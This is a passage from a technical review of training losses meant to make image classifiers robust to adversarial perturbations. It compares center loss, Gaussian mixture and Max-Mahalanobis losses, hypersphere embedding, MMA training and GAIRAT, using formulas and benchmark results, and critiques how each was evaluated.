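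In one dimension, suppose class A has its centre at 1 and $\sigma=2$, and class B has its centre at −1 and $\sigma=1$, with no offsets. The logit gap in favour of A is $8-(z-3)^2$. It is largest at 3, so the loss for A reaches its minimum, about 0.0003, well beyond A's centre. For class B, the loss approaches zero only as the feature moves infinitely far from 3, in either direction. A feature at 10 is classified as B, although it is closer to A's centre. The theorem describes the same behaviour in many dimensions. If the correct class has the smaller $\sigma$, lowering the loss pushes its features outwards and their density falls towards zero.

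But Pang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the theorem does not apply to plain cross-entropy. When the $\sigma$ values are equal, the surfaces of constant loss are flat. The space between two parallel planes has infinite volume, so the formula gives no density. This leaves the weaker claim that plain cross-entropy contains no term that gathers the features. Even when the $\sigma$ values are unequal, the squared radius grows only in proportion to $|\log C|$, and Pang and colleagues expect batch normalisation to keep real features from drifting indefinitely.

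They also argue that softmax divides the training data too finely. With $K$ classes and $N$ images, $N_{k,\tilde k}$ averages about $N/K^2$, which is less than two for ImageNet's 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes. This conclusion depends on the approximation, which sorts images by their strongest rival class. In the proof, they count only the images with one strongest rival but divide by the volume of the whole spherical shell, including the parts where another rival is stronger. Two images of the same class can be close neighbours in feature space even if their strongest rivals differ.

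### Center loss

The most direct way to gather features is to penalise their distance from a class centre. Wen and colleagues introduced center loss for this purpose in 2016, in work on face recognition. They added it to cross-entropy:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z-c_y\|_2^2 .$$

The centre $c_y$ follows the average feature of class $y$ during training, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

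Center loss fails if used alone, because a network can eliminate the penalty by mapping every image to the zero vector, which draws all the centres to zero and makes the classes indistinguishable. Cross-entropy is needed to keep the classes apart, but Pang and colleagues argue that the compromise between the two losses leaves the clusters too loose. In *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018) also call the combination inconsistent, because softmax compares features with weight vectors through inner products, while the penalty uses Euclidean distances from separate centres.

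### The Gaussian mixture loss

Wan and colleagues use one kind of distance for both purposes. They assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud, with a learned mean $\mu_k$ and learned variances in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$. The distance from class $k$ is

$$d_k=\tfrac12(z-\mu_k)^\top\Lambda_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k),$$

and with equally common classes the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss is

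$$L=-\log\frac{|\Lambda_y|^{-1/2}e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y}}{|\Lambda_y|^{-1/2}e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y}+\sum_{k\ne y}|\Lambda_k|^{-1/2}e^{-d_k}}+\lambda\left(d_y+\tfrac12\log|\Lambda_y|\right).$$

The first term is a cross-entropy based on distances, and $\alpha$ adds a margin. If all classes have the same variances, the correct class gets the highest probability only when $(1+\alpha)d_y$ is smaller than every other $d_k$. This term alone would not produce compact clusters, because a feature can be far from its own class mean and still be classified correctly if the other means are farther away. The second term therefore pulls each feature towards its class mean. When all variances equal one, the second term is center loss plus a constant.

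Pang and colleagues leave out the second term when they fit this loss into their theorem, so their conclusion about scattering applies to a reduced version of the loss. In the full loss, for given variances, the penalty grows as features move away from their mean. The follow-up *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020) repeats that the classification term alone need not produce Gaussian clusters, and attributes improved robustness to the symmetry of the feature space.

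On unaltered images the method worked well. A ResNet with 110 layers misclassified 6.43% of CIFAR-10 test images after training with cross-entropy, 5.32% with center loss added and 4.96% with the Gaussian mixture loss. Its effect on robustness was much smaller. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Wan and colleagues found these error rates under the one-step attack FGSM:

| Training loss | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
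|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24.08% | 75.56% | 84.87% |
| Cross-entropy with center loss | 43.13% | 67.17% | 85.49% |
| Gaussian mixture | 23.63% | 64.40% | 81.62% |

They concluded that all three networks seemed vulnerable, and proposed using the clusters to detect adversarial images instead. The classifier would refuse to answer if a feature lay too far from the mean of its predicted class. They set the threshold so that the share of adversarial images accepted equalled the share of normal images refused. At a budget of 0.3, this share was 37.7% for cross-entropy, 10.2% for center loss and 3.1% for the Gaussian mixture. An attack that also moved features towards the mean of a wrong class raised the Gaussian mixture's share only to 4.3%. But that attack took a single step, so the test gives little idea of how well detection would work against an attack that takes many steps.

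### Centres fixed in advance

Learned centres can end up close together. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, compute the centres before training and keep them fixed. Every centre has the same length, and the arrangement makes the smallest distance between any two as large as possible. (The Mahalanobis distance in the title measures distance relative to the spread of a cluster. With the same unit variance in every direction, it is the ordinary Euclidean distance.)

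The best arrangement follows from a short argument. Let $K$ centres have length 10. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

$$100K+\sum_{i\ne j}\mu_i^{*\top}\mu_j^*\ge0 .$$

The sum has $K(K-1)$ terms, which means that their average is at least $-100/(K-1)$. The largest inner product cannot be lower than the average, so the best possible arrangement gives every pair exactly this value. For ten classes it is about −11.1, and

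$$\|\mu_i^*-\mu_j^*\|^2=100+100+\frac{200}{9}\approx222,\qquad \|\mu_i^*-\mu_j^*\|\approx14.9 .$$

Each boundary runs halfway between two centres, 7.45 from each. Three centres arranged this way form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Ten centres need at least nine dimensions. The algorithm places the first centre along one axis. For each later centre, it chooses coordinates that give the required inner products with the earlier ones, then sets the coordinate on the next axis to give the centre the right length.

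This arrangement places the centres only slightly farther apart than a typical random one would. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular centres of length 10 lie $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14.1, apart. The main advantage of the arrangement is that no two centres end up closer together by chance.

Pang, Du and Zhu model each class as a Gaussian cloud around its fixed centre and train with the cross-entropy of the resulting probabilities. Since all centres have the same length, the loss simplifies:

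$$L_{\text{MMLDA}}=-\log\frac{e^{-\frac12\|z-\mu_y^*\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\frac12\|z-\mu_l^*\|^2}}=-\log\frac{e^{z^\top\mu_y^*}}{\sum_l e^{z^\top\mu_l^*}} .$$

This is ordinary softmax cross-entropy with a frozen last layer and no offsets. It does not make a feature stop at its centre. A feature only a tenth of the way from the origin to its centre already has a logit gap of 11.1 and a loss of about 0.00013, so the training signal has almost vanished while the feature is still at a distance of 9 from the centre. Because the $\sigma$ values are equal, Theorem 1 does not apply to this loss either.

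On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.04, slightly above 8/255, the network reportedly kept 91.2% accuracy under BIM, compared with 5.5% for cross-entropy. In the same experiments, a version of BIM that aims for the least likely class reduced accuracy to 70.0%, so robust accuracy was at most 70.0%. With a budget of 0.20, which makes the noise plainly visible, accuracy was 89.7% under BIM and 31.2% under the targeted version. All three researchers also worked on the later paper by Pang and colleagues, where a network trained with the same loss had 9.7% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255.

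### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The later paper keeps the fixed centres and removes softmax from training. Its Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss is half the squared distance from the correct centre:

$$L_{\text{MMC}}=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y^*\|_2^2 .$$

The gradient with respect to the feature is $z-\mu_y^*$, which is zero only at the centre. Because the centres never move, the features cannot all collapse to one point, as they can with center loss. At test time the network outputs the class whose centre is nearest to the feature.

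The loss now tells us how far the feature is from its centre. An image with loss $C$ has its feature at distance $\sqrt{2C}$, so a loss of 0.5 means a distance of 1 and a feature margin of at least 6.45. Any loss below 27.8 guarantees a correct classification. Theorem 2 expresses the same property as a density:

$$\mathrm{SD}(z)\propto\frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{\frac{d-1}{2}}} .$$

This result needs no approximation of the loss, because its surfaces of constant value are exact spheres. The number of images in the numerator is now the whole class, $N_k$, or $N/K$ on average. (The exponent should be $(d-2)/2$, since the proof multiplies the surface of the sphere by the change in loss and not by the thickness of the shell. With many dimensions this hardly matters.)

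Pang and colleagues infer that the density rises exponentially as the loss approaches zero, but this does not follow from the formula alone, because $p_k(C)$ may fall at the same time. For a Gaussian cloud around the centre, the numerator and the corrected denominator shrink together, and the density at the centre is finite. The theorem does establish that if the loss is small for a whole class, the features of that class lie in a small ball.

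Their main test compared the losses on CIFAR-10, using a 32-layer ResNet and PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model predict any wrong class, while a targeted attack is meant to make it predict one chosen in advance.

| Training loss | Unaltered images | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps | Targeted, 50 steps |
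|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | at most 1% |
| Cross-entropy with center loss | 92.8% | 4.4% | 4.3% | at most 1% |
| Gaussian mixture | 92.5% | 19.8% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis | 92.4% | 16.5% | 9.7% | at most 1% |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| MMC, optimal centres | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% | 26.6% |

The targeted attack lowers the measured robust accuracy of discriminant analysis from 9.7% to 1% or less. Only the two MMC networks still classified a substantial share of attacked images correctly. Cross-entropy networks that Pang and colleagues trained adversarially classified between 47.8% and 53.9% correctly under the same untargeted 50-step attack, although they classified only 81% to 84% of unaltered images correctly. The MMC network needed hardly any extra computation.

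Pang and colleagues attribute the 18.4% accuracy with random centres to higher density alone. The comparison doesn't isolate density, since random centres are also well separated and the squared error also replaces softmax. Discriminant analysis is the closest control, because it has the same centres as MMC but keeps softmax. Accuracy rises from 9.7% with discriminant analysis to 24.8% with MMC, which shows that the squared error matters but not whether it works through density. Nar and colleagues also obtained their gains only after switching to a squared loss.

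The adaptive attack on MMC acted on the feature instead of increasing cross-entropy. The untargeted version moved the feature away from its own centre, and the targeted version moved it towards a chosen wrong one. Runs of 100 and 200 steps gave about the same accuracy as 50. Pang and colleagues also used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on randomly altered images. Accuracy fell from 57.0% with 128 samples per estimate to 41.0% with 4,096 and 37.0% with 8,192. The last figure is close to the 36.0% under ten-step PGD.

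They consider this evidence against gradient masking. It does show that SPSA had little advantage over the true gradient. But SPSA optimised the same objective, and moving away from one centre is not always the quickest way to cross into another class's region. Attacks that other researchers designed for MMC are therefore a stricter test than these experiments.

The fixed centres place cats as far from dogs as from ships, a drawback that may not show on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues expect this spacing to suit larger datasets less well. They suggest arranging the centres in a tree of related classes, or letting them shift slightly during training, but tested neither idea. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the original MMC loss raised accuracy under ten-step untargeted PGD from 8.0% to 23.4%.

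### Why two tests of center loss disagree

In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, center loss added less than one percentage point to robust accuracy. Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, reported large gains from the same loss. They gave both terms equal weight, with $\lambda=1$, and trained five networks of each kind. These are their average accuracies on CIFAR-10, with cross-entropy alone before the arrow and with center loss after it:

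| Network | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 71.9% → 69.6% | 8.5% → 27.6% | 9.0% → 47.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.6% → 74.3% | 0.8% → 29.3% | 0.0% → 59.6% |
| DenseNet-40 | 55.4% → 69.9% | 0.3% → 23.9% | 0.0% → 0.2% |

The improvements under PGD are too large and consistent to be chance. The most likely explanation is the attack settings. Agarwal and colleagues don't report the budget or number of steps for their attacks on CIFAR-10. Their plain ResNet-18 kept 68.6% accuracy under FGSM, whereas the ordinary network of Pang, Du and Zhu kept only 20.0% under FGSM at a budget of 0.04. The networks differ, but a gap this wide suggests that Agarwal and colleagues used a much smaller budget. If so, center loss could widen the input margin enough to matter at that budget and still fail at 8/255.

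When Pang, Du and Zhu ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with up to 10,000 steps per setting and no fixed limit on the size of the change, it succeeded on almost every image. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the same loss kept 59.6% accuracy under this attack with ResNet-18 but only 0.2% with DenseNet-40, although the two networks did similarly well under PGD. An attack that stopped too early on ResNet-18 would explain this gap better than real robustness. For a budget of 8/255, the 4.3% that Pang and colleagues measured is more informative because they state their settings.

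Agarwal and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST with only two feature dimensions, so that they could plot the clusters. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, center loss raised its accuracy from 70.3% to 78.9%. The features extended over several hundred units with cross-entropy alone, but only about fifteen with center loss. The distances between classes shrank too, but the clusters shrank even more, so the classes looked better separated.

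The benefit was smaller or absent elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, center loss raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD only from 0.3% to 5.2%. Against a gradient-free attack that changes a single pixel, center loss made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered DenseNet-40's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.1% to 51.4%.

Agarwal and colleagues then combined center loss with adversarial training on images from BIM. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under BIM by 4.4 to 6.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, two networks improved by 3.9 and 1.6 points, but DenseNet-40 fell from 44.5% to 35.9%. These comparisons use one network of each kind and test it on the attack that produced its training images, so they are weaker evidence than the averages over five networks.

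### Separation at several layers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, regard the closeness of different classes in feature space as the main reason for adversarial examples. Their prototype conformity loss adds an explicit push between classes to the pull of center loss. With learned centres $c_j$, which they call prototypes, it is

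$$L_{\text{PC}}=\|z-c_y\|_2-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\Big(\|z-c_j\|_2+\|c_y-c_j\|_2\Big).$$

The loss falls when a feature moves towards its own centre or away from the other centres, and when the centres move apart. Mustafa and colleagues add it to cross-entropy. As written, it has no lower bound. If every feature sits on its own centre, the loss is minus twice the average distance between centres, so scaling up the whole arrangement lowers the loss without changing the arrangement's shape.

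They also apply the loss to layers before the last one, through small side branches that turn each layer's output into a feature vector. They train for 200 passes through the data with cross-entropy alone, then 300 with the combined loss. On a 110-layer ResNet, the loss gave 13.6% accuracy under PGD when applied only near the output, 20.7% at two depths and 27.2% at three. Applying it only at the first layer lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.8% to 74.3% and did not improve accuracy under PGD, probably because early layers don't separate the classes well enough for their features to cluster.

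Mustafa and colleagues support the method with a geometric condition. An attacker who starts from one image can reach a certain set of feature vectors within the budget. If the closest training features of two classes are farther apart than twice the largest radius of any such set, the sets for the two classes cannot overlap. But the loss on unaltered images increases the distance between features without limiting how far an attack can move them, and scaling up the features increases both distances.

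Their summary gives the CIFAR-10 result as 46.7%, which is easy to mistake for the effect of the loss alone. It comes from a network that they also trained on images from PGD:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.8% | 0.01% | not reported |
| With prototype conformity loss | 90.5% | 27.2% | 27.1% |
| The same, plus training on FGSM images | 91.3% | 42.5% | 41.3% |
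| The same, plus training on PGD images | 91.9% | 46.7% | 44.8% |

The same confusion affects their test with adversarial images made for a different network, VGG19. The 88.8% accuracy they highlight again comes from the network trained on PGD images. The network trained with the loss alone reached 76.4%.

The attack on the combined loss uses the learned centres, so it is adaptive, but both PGD columns come from short runs. Mustafa and colleagues used a budget of 0.03 and ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value can therefore reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Going from ten larger steps to fifty lowered the accuracy of the MMC network from 36.0% to 24.8%, so the 27.2% for prototype conformity loss is probably too high as well.

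## The view that margins must be learned on perturbed inputs: angular and input-space margins

Mustafa and colleagues reached their best robust accuracy, 46.7%, only after adding PGD images to the training set. Some researchers take results like this to show that a loss makes a network robust only if training applies it to the inputs an attacker would produce. A low loss on unaltered images does not limit how far an attack can move their features, whereas adversarial training requires any margin in the loss to hold at the worst point PGD finds as well.

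Adversarial training with plain cross-entropy already moves the boundary away from the data. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured this effect around images from several datasets and found that adversarial training also makes the boundary less curved. An explicit margin is useful only if it improves on this baseline. Researchers have tried adding a margin as an angle in feature space and as a distance in input space.

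### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, borrowed an angular margin from face recognition. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. They remove the offsets from the last layer, so that each logit is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$h_i=\|w_i\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class $i$. Dividing both vectors by their lengths places them on a sphere of radius one and leaves only the cosine. The training loss multiplies the cosines by a scale $s$ and subtracts a margin $m$ from the correct one:

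$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}} .$$

Suppose a cat picture has a cosine of 0.6 with the cat vector and 0.5 with the dog vector, and there are no other classes. Pang and colleagues use a scale of $s=15$ and a margin of $m=0.2$ on CIFAR-10. At that scale, the logits without the margin are 9 and 7.5, and the loss is 0.20. The margin lowers the cat logit to 6, which raises the loss to 1.70. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to each logit grows from 0.18 to 0.82, so a picture the network already classifies correctly still influences training. The loss returns to 0.20 only when the gap between the cosines reaches 0.3.

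The scale matters because cosines cannot exceed 1. With $s=1$ and ten class vectors spread evenly over the sphere, the probability of the correct class could not exceed about 25%. At test time the network outputs the class with the largest cosine, without the margin.

Subtracting a margin $m$ from the cosine is one of three common designs. *The Achilles' Heel of Angular Margins* (2026), a paper on recognising speakers by voice, also describes losses that multiply the angle by $m$ or add $m$ to it. It says that adding $m$ to the angle makes training unstable because the slope of the arccosine grows without limit as the angle approaches zero.

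### Why normalisation should help

Pang and colleagues argue that fixing the lengths improves both halves of adversarial training. In the attack, the logit gap between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ is $\|w_y-w_j\|\,\|z\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $z$ and $w_y-w_j$. Only the cosine can change sign, so only the cosine can change the decision. But the gradient of the product also has a component that shortens $z$, which wastes part of each attack step.

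To test this, they attacked an ordinary network with and without feature normalisation in the attack's objective. One PGD step reduced accuracy to 62.9% with normalisation and 67.1% without it, and two steps reduced it to 33.8% and 50.4%, respectively. In adversarial training, three PGD steps with hypersphere embedding made a network more robust to 20-step PGD than seven steps without it. By the product rule, however, the wasted part is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so it vanishes as the image approaches the boundary. The benefit should therefore be largest in the first few steps of an attack.

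The same product appears in the gradient for the network's weights. Without normalisation, the network can lower the loss on easy images by lengthening their feature vectors, and long feature vectors then dominate the update. With normalisation, easy images soon reach high cosines and contribute little, so more of the update comes from hard images, which in adversarial training are mostly the perturbed ones.

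Normalising the class vectors addresses a different imbalance, in which some classes receive more of the adversarial examples than others. An untargeted attack on a dog picture, for example, is more likely to produce the answer "cat" than "plane". Without normalisation, the class vectors can change in length as well as direction, and their lengths may oscillate during training. Normalisation fixes the lengths, so only the directions are learned.

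### Gains from hypersphere embedding

Pang and colleagues added hypersphere embedding to the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES, which are all kinds of adversarial training. Logit pairing trains on both unaltered and perturbed images and penalises differences between their logits. TRADES trains on unaltered images and penalises any change in the predicted probabilities when the attack perturbs those images. The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a wide ResNet with and without hypersphere embedding. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks had a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

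| Attack | PGD training | Logit pairing | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.75 → 86.19 | 87.18 → 89.91 | 84.62 → 84.88 |
| FGSM | 59.70 → 63.77 | 58.99 → 65.08 | 61.02 → 65.69 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97 → 59.36 | 52.29 → 57.69 | 56.48 → 62.02 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63 → 57.59 | 50.13 → 51.78 | 54.84 → 60.75 |
| MIM (PGD with momentum), 20 steps | 55.08 → 60.19 | 53.35 → 58.63 | 57.14 → 62.71 |
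| DeepFool (smallest change across the boundary) | 57.26 → 61.56 | 59.40 → 65.19 | 60.70 → 60.48 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.00 → 84.07 | 84.96 → 87.86 | 81.13 → 81.44 |
| Feature attack | 52.38 → 52.88 | 49.55 → 48.64 | 55.09 → 58.13 |
| FAB | 51.23 → 54.45 | 50.54 → 51.86 | 53.58 → 53.50 |

Under 20-step PGD, all three methods gain more than five percentage points. The changes under the feature attack and FAB are much less consistent, ranging from −0.9 to 3.2 points. The Carlini–Wagner row is uninformative because that attack hardly worked on any of the networks.

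The method also improved two faster kinds of adversarial training. With FastAT, accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 46.4% to 52.6%, while training time increased only from 11.38 to 11.48 minutes. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with FreeAT improved from 31.4% to 39.9%.

Little of this came from the angular margin. With PGD training, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.0% without normalisation, 54.5% when only the features were normalised and 53.9% when only the class vectors were. Normalising both gave 59.0%, and adding the margin raised this to 59.4%. The margin mattered more with TRADES, where increasing $m$ from 0 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.0%, though a margin of 0.5 lowered it to 56.3%.

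### The scale of the attack

Most of the gain from adding hypersphere embedding to PGD training disappeared when Pang and colleagues attacked the network with its own training loss, including the scale and the margin. Accuracy fell to 55.3% with 20 attack steps and 52.5% with 500, only 1.3 and 0.9 points above the accuracy of the network without hypersphere embedding under ordinary PGD.

The scale probably explains much of the difference. As their formulas define it, the ordinary attack maximises the cross-entropy of the unscaled cosines, and its gradient weights each wrong class by its softmax probability. If the closest rival has a cosine of 0.5 and a distant class has −0.1, the rival gets only 1.8 times as much weight as the distant class. With $s=15$ it gets about 8,100 times as much. The unscaled attack therefore pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes at once instead of concentrating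 on the nearest. Most of the measured gain came from normalising both sets of vectors, which is also the step that confines the logits to values between −1 and 1.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) also found that hypersphere embedding improved accuracy under PGD but not under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of PGD-trained models under 20-step PGD from 56.0% to 59.4%, while their accuracy under AutoAttack went from 51.8% to 51.7%. For TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 53.1% to 52.1%. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Pang and colleagues had reported 53.2% under AutoAttack for PGD training with hypersphere embedding, but gave no matching figure for the same training without it.

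Fakorede and colleagues thought that existing methods made too little use of the angles. They dropped the margin and added two penalties:

$$L+\alpha\,(\theta'_y)^2+\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i}\max_{j\ne i}\cos\angle(w_i,w_j).$$

Here $\theta'_y$ is the angle between the feature vector of the perturbed image and the correct class vector. The first penalty gathers perturbed images around their class vector, and the second pushes each class vector away from its nearest neighbour. The method, Angular-AT, reached 63.3% accuracy under 500-step PGD but only 52.7% under AutoAttack. The latter is 0.9 points above plain PGD training and slightly below plain TRADES.

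The compactness penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.0% to 53.1%. The separation penalty alone raised it to 51.2%, a change about as large as the variation between runs. With both penalties, accuracy was lower than with compactness alone. These results support gathering the features of perturbed images together, though the improvement is small, and give little support to spreading the class vectors apart.

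Angles can also guide the choice of training images. *Angular Gradient Sign Method* (2025) studied networks whose features lie in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to hierarchies, and found that attacks worked mainly by changing the angle of a feature vector. But training on images perturbed to change this angle improved robustness only modestly and reduced accuracy on unaltered images more than training on FGSM images did.

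### A linear estimate of the input margin

An angular margin still leaves open how far the image is from the boundary in pixels. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, put an estimate of this distance into the loss. If the logits were linear functions of the image, the distance to the boundary between classes $y$ and $j$ would be

$$\tilde d_j=\frac{h_y-h_j}{\|\nabla_x h_y-\nabla_x h_j\|_q} .$$

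The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $q=1$, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes for all pixel values. If the gap is 2 and the slopes add up to 100, the estimated distance is 0.02, or about 5/255. If the feature vector replaces the image, the formula gives the feature margin, which is exact because the last layer is linear.

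The loss penalises every image whose estimated distance falls short of a target $\gamma$:

$$\max\{0,\;\gamma-\tilde d_j\},$$

with either the sum or the largest value taken over the wrong classes. Elsayed and colleagues applied it to the input and to several hidden layers, with a small amount of cross-entropy added. To save memory, they treated the denominator as a constant when they computed the weight update. The update could then widen the logit gap but did not directly make the slopes gentler. On MNIST the shortcut made almost no difference to accuracy.

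Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1, accuracy under FGSM rose from 33% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, with the same budget, the best margin network was about 14 points more accurate than the cross-entropy network on adversarial images made for another cross-entropy network. All the attacks were FGSM or its iterative version. FGSM relies on the same linear approximation as the loss, so it is a poor test of whether the boundary bends closer to the image in some other direction. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, concluded that losses based on such local approximations had not achieved strong robustness.

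### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues replaced the estimate with an actual search for the boundary. In their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the ideal objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-m_{\text{input}}(x_i)\}+\beta\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}L(x_j),$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the margin beyond which an image needs no further work. The input margin is itself the result of a search that depends on the weights, so it is not obvious how to compute its gradient. Their main theorem removes this difficulty: lowering the loss at the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class increases the margin, if the training step is suitably small.

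A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the loss be the negative logit margin, which is zero at the decision boundary. Suppose the loss is −2 on the original image and rises by 0.5 for each unit of change in pixel value. It reaches zero after 4 units, so the input-space margin is 4. If a weight update lowers the loss at that boundary point by 0.5 without changing the slope, the margin grows to 5.

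Adversarial training with a budget of 8 would instead lower the loss at 8, where it is +2. This could happen because the curve becomes flatter beyond the boundary, while the boundary itself stays at 4 or even moves closer. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the worst logit-margin loss within a fixed budget increases a lower bound on the margin if the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger. Their practical algorithm therefore finds a separate distance for each image:

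1. Split the batch into images that the network classifies correctly and images that it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run PGD with the perturbation length stored from its previous visit. Then search along the direction found, halving the interval each time, for the point where the loss crosses zero. Store the new length.
3. Keep the perturbed image only if this length is below $d_{\max}$.
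4. Update the weights with cross-entropy, giving the perturbed images a weight of 2/3, the unaltered correct images 1/3 and the wrong images 1.

Step 4 includes the unaltered images because without them the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. For the search, Ding and colleagues replace the highest wrong logit with the smooth function $\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{h_j}$. The crossing then occurs where the correct class has a probability of exactly one half. Every perturbed image therefore has a cross-entropy of about 0.69, and the gradient for its correct logit has size 0.5. MMA training thus solves the problem of weak gradients on confidently classified images by changing only where it applies cross-entropy.

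The theorem assumes that the search finds the smallest successful perturbation, but PGD followed by a search in one direction may find a larger one. The margins still grew in practice. Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 training images, using a stronger attack and a Euclidean budget. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 with PGD training, compared with 20.4% with MMA training.

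They then tested the CIFAR-10 networks with 320 PGD attacks per image, 10 computed on the network itself and 310 transferred from other networks. For TRADES, they used a network that the method's inventors had published. The number after each method is its training budget or its $d_{\max}$, in units of 1/255, and accuracies are percentages.

| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
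|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| PGD, 16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| PGD, 24 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| MMA, 12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
| MMA, 32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, MMA training was only 0.7 points better than PGD training, and a later evaluation with AutoAttack gave it a lower robust accuracy. TRADES did clearly better at this budget. The advantage of MMA training is that the choice of $d_{\max}$ hardly matters. PGD training with a budget of 24 failed completely, while MMA training with $d_{\max}=32$ still produced a usable network, because it does not train the network to withstand perturbations far beyond an image's current margin. Raising the PGD budget gradually from zero also prevented the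 failure, and the resulting network reached 58.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.1% at 8/255. Much of the benefit at large budgets therefore comes from not starting with perturbations that are too big.

### Weighting images by their margin

A simpler way to use the input margin is to keep the perturbation budget fixed and give more weight to images near the decision boundary. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observe that even large networks have difficulty fitting all perturbed training images. They argue that training should devote this limited capacity to the images that are easiest to attack.

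Their method, GAIRAT, counts the PGD steps $\kappa$ for which an image keeps its correct label, out of at most $K$. The loss on the perturbed image then gets the weight

$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big),$$

which the method rescales so that the weights in each batch add up to one. With $\lambda=0$ and $K=10$, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1 before rescaling. The weight is 0.5 if the image withstands five steps and 0.000045 if it withstands all ten. Training therefore almost ignores the images that are already robust. A very large $\lambda$ would make all the weights equal again.

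*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) found that GAIRAT was less robust than it had appeared. Multiplying the logits by ten inside the attack, which leaves every prediction unchanged, lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from the reported 53.8% to 43.9%. A network trained with ordinary adversarial training had 46.7% accuracy under the unmodified attack, and the multiplication made the attack weaker against it, so the GAIRAT network was the less robust of the two. Running the usual attack for longer would not have revealed the problem, because even 200 small PGD steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

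Hitaj and colleagues call this gradient masking. Very large logits are unlikely to be the cause, because multiplying them by ten would shrink the gradient further. More likely, the logits were close together and the attack pushed towards all the wrong classes at once, much as it does with unscaled cosines. In both cases, a change in the training loss altered the scale of the logits, and PGD with ordinary cross-entropy then overestimated the robustness.

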